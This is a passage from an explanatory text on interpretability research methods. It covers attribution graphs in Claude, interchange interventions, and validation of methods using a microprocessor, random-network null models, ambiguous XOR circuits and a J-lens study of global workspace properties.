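The full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. For each node, they divide the size of each incoming effect, ignoring its sign, by the total size of all incoming effects. This gives each input a share. To calculate a node's influence on the output, they multiply the shares along each path from the node to the output and add up the results. If "Texas" accounts for 60% of the input to "say Austin", which accounts for half of the input to the logit of "Austin",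 this path adds 0.3 to the influence of "Texas". Removing the nodes with the least influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

A graph is only a hypothesis about how the original model works. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate groups of features in that model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

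### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

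The graph contained both a two-step path and a shortcut that bypassed "Texas". In the two-step path, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which activated "say Austin" features. A parallel path led from "capital" to "say a capital" and then to "say Austin".

Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

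The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce that particular city, so this is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. The result doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer comes from the two-step path and how much from the shortcut.

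Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. But the interventions were strong, often setting features to negative multiples of their usual activation. The procedure also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, because it holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. The researchers therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

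The researchers used the same approach to study rhyme. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected features for a different word at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has since used similar graphs to study how planning depends on model size.

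### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the published diagrams show a small fraction of what the model does.

Many failures of attribution graphs come from treating attention as fixed, so the graphs show what information attention heads move but not why. For example, an induction head can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and raised its own logit. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option, without showing how the model identified that option as correct. Anthropic published a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs in July 2025, according to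 RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays the company's feed.

Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation that matters. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd capital letters and scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which is a problem when the explanation is that something kept a feature inactive, as when a familiar name suppresses a "can't answer" feature.

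The transcoder may also compute the model's result in a different way. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the repeated steps with features in the first layer. That made the graph easier to read, but if the chain exists in the model, the simpler graph misrepresents the computation. A February 2026 post on GreaterWrong claims more broadly in its title that cross-layer transcoders are "incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits".

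Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and in its linear stand-in, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The errors grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects could become badly wrong. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

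### Successors in 2026

Other groups have rebuilt the method for open models and, according to Neuronpedia, reproduced many of the original findings. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that process both images and text.

A more basic change is to drop the transcoder. Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using its ordinary MLP neurons, which makes error nodes unnecessary. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups as in Claude, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling each group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital"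 neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

This makes it less likely that the two-step path is an artefact of the transcoder. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons by their descriptions and set the strength of each intervention for the example, so the result is little evidence about the other 234 neurons. They also needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour on the subject–verb agreement task.

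*ADAG* (2026), by the same researchers, automated the grouping and labelling of neurons. It gives each neuron a profile based on its effects in the graph, clusters neurons with similar profiles, and has a language model describe each cluster. In November 2026, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* searched for groups of neurons on a larger scale.

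### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

An attribution graph describes how parts of a network affect one another, while causal abstraction tests whether those parts carry out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing the variable has the same result as changing the part. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), Geiger and colleagues were the first to apply the idea to AI models, and they set out a general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

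Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third:

S = X + Y, output = S + Z

The researcher suspects that one part of the network holds S. To test this, they take a base input, (2, 3, 4), and a source input, (5, 1, 8). In the algorithm, they keep the base input but replace S with its value from the source input, which is 5 + 1 = 6. The output becomes 6 + 4 = 10. In the network, they run the base input but replace the part's activation with its activation on the source input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 10.

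This is activation patching with an exact prediction, called an interchange intervention. The prediction rules out many alternatives:

| What the part holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 |
| X + Y | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| X | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| Z | 2 + 3 + 8 = 13 |
| The total | 14 |

An experiment that recorded only whether the output changed could not tell the last four apart.

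The researcher repeats the swap for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the algorithm and the network give the same output. Some agreement occurs by chance. If the numbers range from 1 to 10, two random inputs have the same X + Y about 7% of the time, so even a part that does nothing would score about 7%.

A variable can be spread across several neurons, so a researcher can also look for a set of directions that holds it and swap only the activation along those directions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) did this in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compared five possibilities: a layer had not yet added any of the numbers, had added one of the three pairs, or had added all three numbers. In layers 1 to 4, swaps of the individual numbers had high accuracy,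 which suggests that the model had not yet added them.

Yet the hypothesis that the model had already added all three numbers scored perfectly in every layer, even the early ones. The two results are compatible because, if a part holds X, Y and Z separately, replacing its activation carries over all three numbers from the source, and later layers then add them. The output is the same as if the part had held the total. A perfect score therefore does not show that the network has already computed a variable at the point where the researcher swaps it.

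A high score is still some of the best evidence for how a computation is organised, provided that rival algorithms predict different outputs and those predictions are wrong. In the example, it would show that later parts of the network can correctly combine a new value of S with the old value of Z, but not how the network computed S.

Such a test can miss parts of a computation, as Claude's arithmetic shows. On 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimated the sum as roughly 92 and another that computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. An algorithm with a single variable for the sum could pass every swap made after these paths had joined, even though it includes neither path. To test the last-digit path, a researcher has to include it in the algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this on a text where the model had to work out a journal's year of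 publication. When they replaced the features for "6 + 9" with those for "9 + 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the last-digit path implies.

The score is also an average over the chosen inputs, so an accuracy of 90% could mean that the algorithm describes the network perfectly on most inputs but the network does something else on the rest. A flexible enough search for the right directions may also find ones that make a wrong algorithm fit. Researchers can guard against this by testing the directions on new inputs and running the same search on a network with random weights.

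## Do the methods find the right explanation when the answer is known?

When a researcher proposes a circuit for a language model, nobody has the true algorithm to compare it with. Faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy measure how well the explanation fits the network, but a wrong explanation might fit just as well. To see how often this happens, researchers try their methods on systems that people already understand, on networks that contain no mechanism to find, and on networks so small that a computer can list the explanations that meet the methods' criteria.

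### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 argument about whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the parts and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would remove one transistor from each of a hundred radios and perhaps find that the damaged ones make a peculiar buzzing noise.

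Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System. An earlier team had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation built from this wiring is accurate enough to run early video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours. They could record every transistor without noise and change any of them.

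Electrical engineers know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. To add two numbers, these signals connect the registers that hold the numbers to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would recover this organisation.

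They began with the wiring. They then disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Disabling any one of the rest, about 45% of the total, made no difference.

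No transistor in the chip is specific to a game. Each does a simple job, such as helping to add two digits, and disabling it breaks any game whose start-up code needs that job. If only Donkey Kong subtracted numbers while starting up, someone who did not know the chip might mistake a transistor needed only for subtraction for a Donkey Kong transistor, until they tried a fourth game that also subtracts.

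The other methods also found real patterns, and most of these patterns resembled ones that neuroscientists find in brains.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", including ones that store a value and ones that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not show how it carries out an instruction |
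| Tuning curves: how often a transistor switches on at each brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong tuning | None of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording show is directly related to the pixel's brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between most pairs, but strong coordination across the group | What the transistors are coordinating to do |
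| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality: whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator (which holds results) | The accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarising all the transistors with six signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information between clock ticks |

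Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect these methods to work better on brains than on the chip, because brains also contain parts that switch their inputs and outputs, and rhythms that may act as clocks. They do discuss differences that could let a method work on a brain even though it fails on the chip. Neurons are noisy and come in hundreds of types, brains can often work around damage, and evolution produced brains without a plan.

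Jonas and Kording also accept that better experiments were possible. A game uses many parts of the chip at once, and the simulation covered only the start of each game. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, the lesions could have identified the parts that carry it out. A researcher who knew that processors contain adders could also have looked for one. The study therefore tests a use of the methods that they themselves describe as naive.

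The objection about brains is weaker for neural networks, which are more like the chip than brains are because researchers can record and change everything in them. The objection about better experiments is stronger, because researchers can compare two prompts that differ in a single word, or test for one particular variable with an interchange intervention. These are close to the experiments that Jonas and Kording wished they had. Jonas and Kording's results are a strong warning against removing units one by one and measuring performance on a broad task, but not against activation patching with well-chosen prompts.

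### Networks built around a known algorithm

Researchers can also build a transformer whose algorithm they know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights, so they know what every part is for. Compiled models are useful test cases, but they are less realistic than trained ones, and nobody is likely to write a full language model this way.

*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise by training 86 small transformers to implement known circuits. During training, the researchers swapped activations between inputs and penalised the network when its output differed from the intended algorithm's. They also discouraged parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output.

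Researchers used these models to compare methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly matter, found the true circuits much more accurately than a method that learns which parts to keep. A method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did about as well as ACDC, which is encouraging because large models require faster methods like this. However, each of these networks performs only one small task, while a language model does many at once. The comparison can therefore identify methods that are unlikely to work on a language model, but it can't show that the others will.

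Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so larger benchmarks that use these models cannot check a method's result against a known answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, compared methods of finding circuits and methods of finding variables. It scores circuits mainly by their faithfulness, averaged over circuits of different sizes, and variables by how often an intervention changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. The best method for variables was distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions to make interchange interventions succeed. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

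Such scores can show that one method beats another by a given standard, but not that the standard identifies the true mechanism. Comparing candidates with published circuits does not solve this problem, because published circuits are hypotheses too. For example, the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small failed some completeness tests by a wide margin. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) therefore scores published circuits alongside new candidates instead of assuming that the published ones are better. It compares connections as well as units, because two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

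Researchers can test autoencoders more directly by constructing activations from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding together about 20 of them. They gave their autoencoders the right number of features and the right average number of active ones, which a researcher studying a real model would not know.

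They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. By this measure, BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200 features, while the fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. TopK allows exactly 20 active features on every input, while BatchTopK allows 20 on average across a batch, and this small difference determined whether the method worked. A researcher who saw only the reconstruction scores of the other three would not have known they had failed.

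They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. These percentages may not carry over to language models, whose features are unlikely to be random and independent. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

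### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A then-standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, they got this result because they did not correct for the number of tests. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about 50 voxels will appear to respond to the photographs. The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests.

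The same paper repeats the demonstration with a BERT whose weights are random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations between the sentences' sentiment and the main directions along which the activations varied. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold. The researchers deliberately applied no correction, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant after one.

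They also trained a probe on the random network, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to explain as a statistical accident, because a random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and the difference can persist through many random layers. The probe can then learn from its labels which words tend to appear in bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

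### Testing against a null model

A probe's accuracy on a trained network therefore needs a better comparison than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole analysis on many null models, such as copies of the network with new random weights. If B is the number of null models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

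If 7 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is weak evidence of a difference. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the 5% threshold if none of them does as well as the trained one, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The researchers applied this test to three familiar kinds of probing result, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for sentiment did much better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT. But they didn't reliably beat probes of the random networks at any layer, although they came closer to doing so at the later layers. Beating chance was therefore poor evidence that training had created a representation of sentiment. This doesn't show that BERT doesn't represent sentiment, because the probes used only 1,000 sentences and a larger sample might reveal a difference.

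For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did reliably better than the random networks, and the margin was much smaller than their margin over the usual baseline. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words themselves.

Finally, the researchers tested the claim that language models contain a map of the world. In Pythia-160M, a probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. They kept the model's learned embeddings and randomised its later layers. Using the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, it explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model. Most of the map was therefore in the embeddings, and the trained layers made a smaller contribution.

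In this case, randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training created the information at all, rather than whether the later layers added anything to the learned embeddings. Partly trained networks can show when the information appeared. Researchers therefore have to choose a null model that lacks the mechanism they claim to have found but is otherwise as similar as possible to the trained network.

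Null models are also useful for interventions. Vig and colleagues, for example, used a random network to show that GPT-2's gender bias came from training. But passing such a test is only weak evidence for an explanation, because training changes a network in many ways. An explanation can score better on the trained network than on a random one and still describe the trained one badly.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

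Autoencoder features can fail this test even when they look good. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then judged whether marked tokens in texts were ones that activated the feature.

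In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, so a repeated word no longer had the same vector. The scores then fell almost to chance, which suggests that the features of the random networks mostly reflected the input. Rare words are sparse features of any text, and an autoencoder can find them even in an untrained network.

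Trained and random networks did differ in some studies. In the smallest Pythia models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference. Another study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, do not correspond to single rare words in the input.

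Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random language models that the standard scores missed. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation spreads over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. High entropy alone does not show that features are abstract, because the noise control also had high entropy. But high entropy combined with a good description score is evidence that training produced features that do more than detect particular words.

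Korznikov and colleagues applied a similar test to the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder, which largely determines when each feature is active. In a third, they let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they found that such restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

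| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a known concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last result is the most worrying, because interventions are supposed to catch features that merely look right. But the version whose directions could move slightly let each one turn by up to 37 degrees, so these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, and turning it by 37 degrees can raise its cosine similarity with that feature from about 0 to 0.6. The results show that the scores are bad at telling well-learned features from poorly learned ones, but not that the features of a fully trained autoencoder are random.

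### When several explanations fit

Even if a network contains a mechanism, more than one explanation of it may pass every test. A simple example is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. One way to compute it is

(A or B) and not (A and B)

and another is

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas agree on every input but use different intermediate steps. A small network can contain both. Give it four hidden units, each of which is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

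P = A or B, Q = A and B, R = A and not B, S = B and not A

Let the output be 1 if P − Q + R + S is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

| A | B | P − Q | R + S | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair, P and Q or R and S, still computes XOR when a researcher sets the other pair to zero. Each pair is therefore a perfectly faithful circuit, but the two circuits imply different algorithms.

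An earlier study by some of the researchers behind the random BERT experiment, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), counted how many explanations fit a trained network. Its main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly. The researchers deleted every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by choosing which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

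They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that could carry it out. They tested only two of the 56 XOR formulas short enough for this network and found 159 places in the network where interchange interventions worked perfectly. Both formulas had such places, so the test could not show which one the network used.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

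These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for a careful study. Méloux and colleagues counted a circuit as perfect if it was faithful, but researchers can also test for completeness and minimality. Some of the 85 circuits may be smaller circuits with useless parts attached, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible circuits remain even after a minimality test. These networks also had far more capacity than XOR needs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model must fit many tasks into its weights, so it may have less room for spare pathways, but it also has far more parts that a researcher could combine into an explanation.

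### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

The test that starts from an algorithm depends on how freely a researcher can match variables to activations. In causal abstraction, the researcher can transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some coordinates between two inputs, and transform the result back. Most studies allow only a rotation, which assumes that the network represents each variable along a set of directions. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without further limits in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

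Sutter and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task will perfectly match any network that solves it if the transformations are unrestricted. The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output. The network must also have enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

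Under these assumptions, a layer's activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated transformation can recover the input and compute whatever variable the algorithm requires. It can then turn the swapped variables into activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts, so the swap succeeds even if the network never computed the variable.

The proof shows only that such a transformation exists, not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained transformations on Pythia models, using a version of the name task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a complicated transformation, interchange interventions reached 100% accuracy on test examples even when the model's weights were random. Sutter and colleagues also found a good match between the algorithm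 and models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task even after training.

Their experiments with a smaller network show that the choice of transformation can also change where the variables seem to be. The network was given two pairs of inputs and had to answer yes if the inputs were equal in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the accuracy of the interventions dropped sharply in the third layer, so the variables seemed easier to find in earlier layers. With a more complicated transformation, this difference disappeared. One of the three algorithms they tried still scored only about 50%, apparently because even the complicated transformation was not powerful enough. The problem is therefore serious in practice, but somewhat more limited than in the theorem.

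### Underspecification and overdetermination

A researcher may be unable to single out one explanation for two different reasons. One is underspecification, where the data do not distinguish between the candidates. For example, if a dataset never includes a case where A and B are both true, "A or B" and "A XOR B" have the same value on every example, so a probe trained to detect one is identical to a probe trained to detect the other. This problem comes from the data and would exist even if the network had only one mechanism.

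The other reason is overdetermination. In the XOR network, P and Q form one sufficient mechanism, and R and S form another. More examples of A and B would not help, because the two mechanisms agree on every possible input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that underspecification mainly affects methods based on prediction, such as probes and autoencoders, and overdetermination mainly affects methods based on intervention.

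The paper recommends a different remedy for each. For underspecification, researchers can restrict the explanations they consider, as they do when they limit the size of a probe. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that this can also help with causal abstraction. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's own ability to do the task. A restricted transformation could therefore distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

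This restriction is hard to justify because rotations will miss any variables that a network stores in a more complicated way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams in a competition based on the MIB benchmark got substantially better at finding variables by using non-linear methods. These methods might be finding variables that rotations miss, or they might be doing more of the computation themselves. Running them on random networks would help to tell which. Preferring simpler explanations would not settle every case either. P and Q form a circuit of the same size as R and S, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit should be enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

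Researchers need more interventions to deal with overdetermination. Suppose A and B are both 0, and a researcher forces R to be 1. The total becomes 1, so the network's output changes from 0 to 1. An explanation that includes only P and Q is wrong because it predicts no change. Forcing P to be 1 rules out the explanation that includes only R and S in the same way. The remaining explanation includes all four units, so in this case the two formulas were both parts of the right explanation.

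If an explanation has to predict the result of every intervention exactly, adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that pass. This is a strong reason to test many kinds of intervention instead of refining one score. But the XOR network has only four hidden units, and its builder knew which ones to change. In a language model, a second pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal it.

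### Does there have to be one answer?

Some researchers would rather treat explanations as useful models than look for a single true one. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation of a neural network is good if it lets people predict or control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu, Geiger and colleagues partly relied on this view when defending trained directions against the charge of being illusions.

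A useful explanation still has to beat a null model, and its usefulness depends on the purpose. Either formula is enough to predict the XOR network's output. But someone who relies on the first formula and deletes P and Q will not stop the network from computing XOR, because R and S will still compute it. Similarly, a safety researcher who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know about every pathway that could produce it.

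Realists, who think that a network implements one particular algorithm, face the same problem because they need evidence that singles out that algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that both groups state which questions an explanation should answer, and report every explanation that fits the evidence when they cannot choose between them. If they tested a circuit like P and Q only by removing everything else, they would report that these two units are sufficient for XOR and that others may be too.

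## Does a theory of the brain help explain a language model?

A theory of the brain can help researchers decide which explanation to test first when several fit the same evidence. The methods in the previous sections mostly borrow techniques from neuroscience, such as decoding and lesions, without assuming much about how brains are organised. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) also borrowed a theory. They looked in Anthropic's Claude models for the properties described by global workspace theory, an account of why people are conscious of some of the information in their brains and not the rest.

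### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Most of this processing is unconscious. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors, so that a person can talk about it, reason with it or act on it. The workspace is small, so representations compete to enter it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed a neural version, in which cells with long-range connections amplify one representation and keep it active.

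Gurnee and colleagues took five properties from this picture:

- Report: the model can put the information into words if asked.
- Directed modulation: the model can hold the information in mind on instruction.
- Internal reasoning: the model uses the information as a step towards an answer.
- Flexible generalisation: many different operations can use the same information.
- Selectivity: routine processing does not depend on it.

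They searched only for representations with the first property, then tested those representations for the other four.

### How the Jacobian lens works

To find what a model could report, Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation in a middle layer into a ranked list of words. It works as follows:

1. Take the residual stream h at one layer and position, and calculate how a very small change in it would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect.
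2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. This gives one matrix J for the layer.
3. To read an activation, multiply it by J, rescale the result as the model does before its output, and multiply by the output matrix U to get a score for every token.

In symbols,

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Averaging over many prompts separates what the model is disposed to say from how it uses a concept in one context. Strengthening the representation of France might mainly raise the logit of "Paris" in a prompt about capitals and that of "euro" in a prompt about money. These context-specific effects should largely average out, leaving a general tendency to make "France" more likely.

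Suppose the stream has two dimensions, U reads "spider" from the first and "eight" from the second, and the later layers on average swap the two coordinates. If h is (1, 3), then Jh is (3, 1), and the lens ranks "spider" first. The older logit lens applies U directly to h, so it would rank "eight" first. The J-lens vector for "spider", which is its direction in this middle layer, is (0, 1). In Claude, the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the logit lens gives mostly noise in earlier layers. Another predecessor, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, and it tends to show the final answer too early and miss the steps that led to it.

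A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so combinations of J-lens vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such sum. A sparse autoencoder also represents an activation as a sum of a few directions, but the J-space uses directions fixed in advance by the vocabulary. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. It has meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, after which the lens mostly shows the next token.

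The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. It shows "photosynthesis", for example, as the fragment "phot".

### Concepts held in mind

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Midway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, then "seven" at later layers. The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

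Without any instruction, the target concept almost never appeared, but this baseline makes the result look stronger than it is, because merely mentioning the concept in the prompt brought it to the top of the lens nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Prompts that described the concept as irrelevant are better evidence of control, since the concept then appeared much less often than after a mere mention. Telling the model not to think about the concept had little effect, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

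### Steps in silent reasoning

A word in the lens could be a by-product of a computation elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping concepts. They measured how strongly an activation contained each of two J-lens vectors, exchanged the two strengths, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions of this kind, Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, gave the answer that fitted the replacement 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time.

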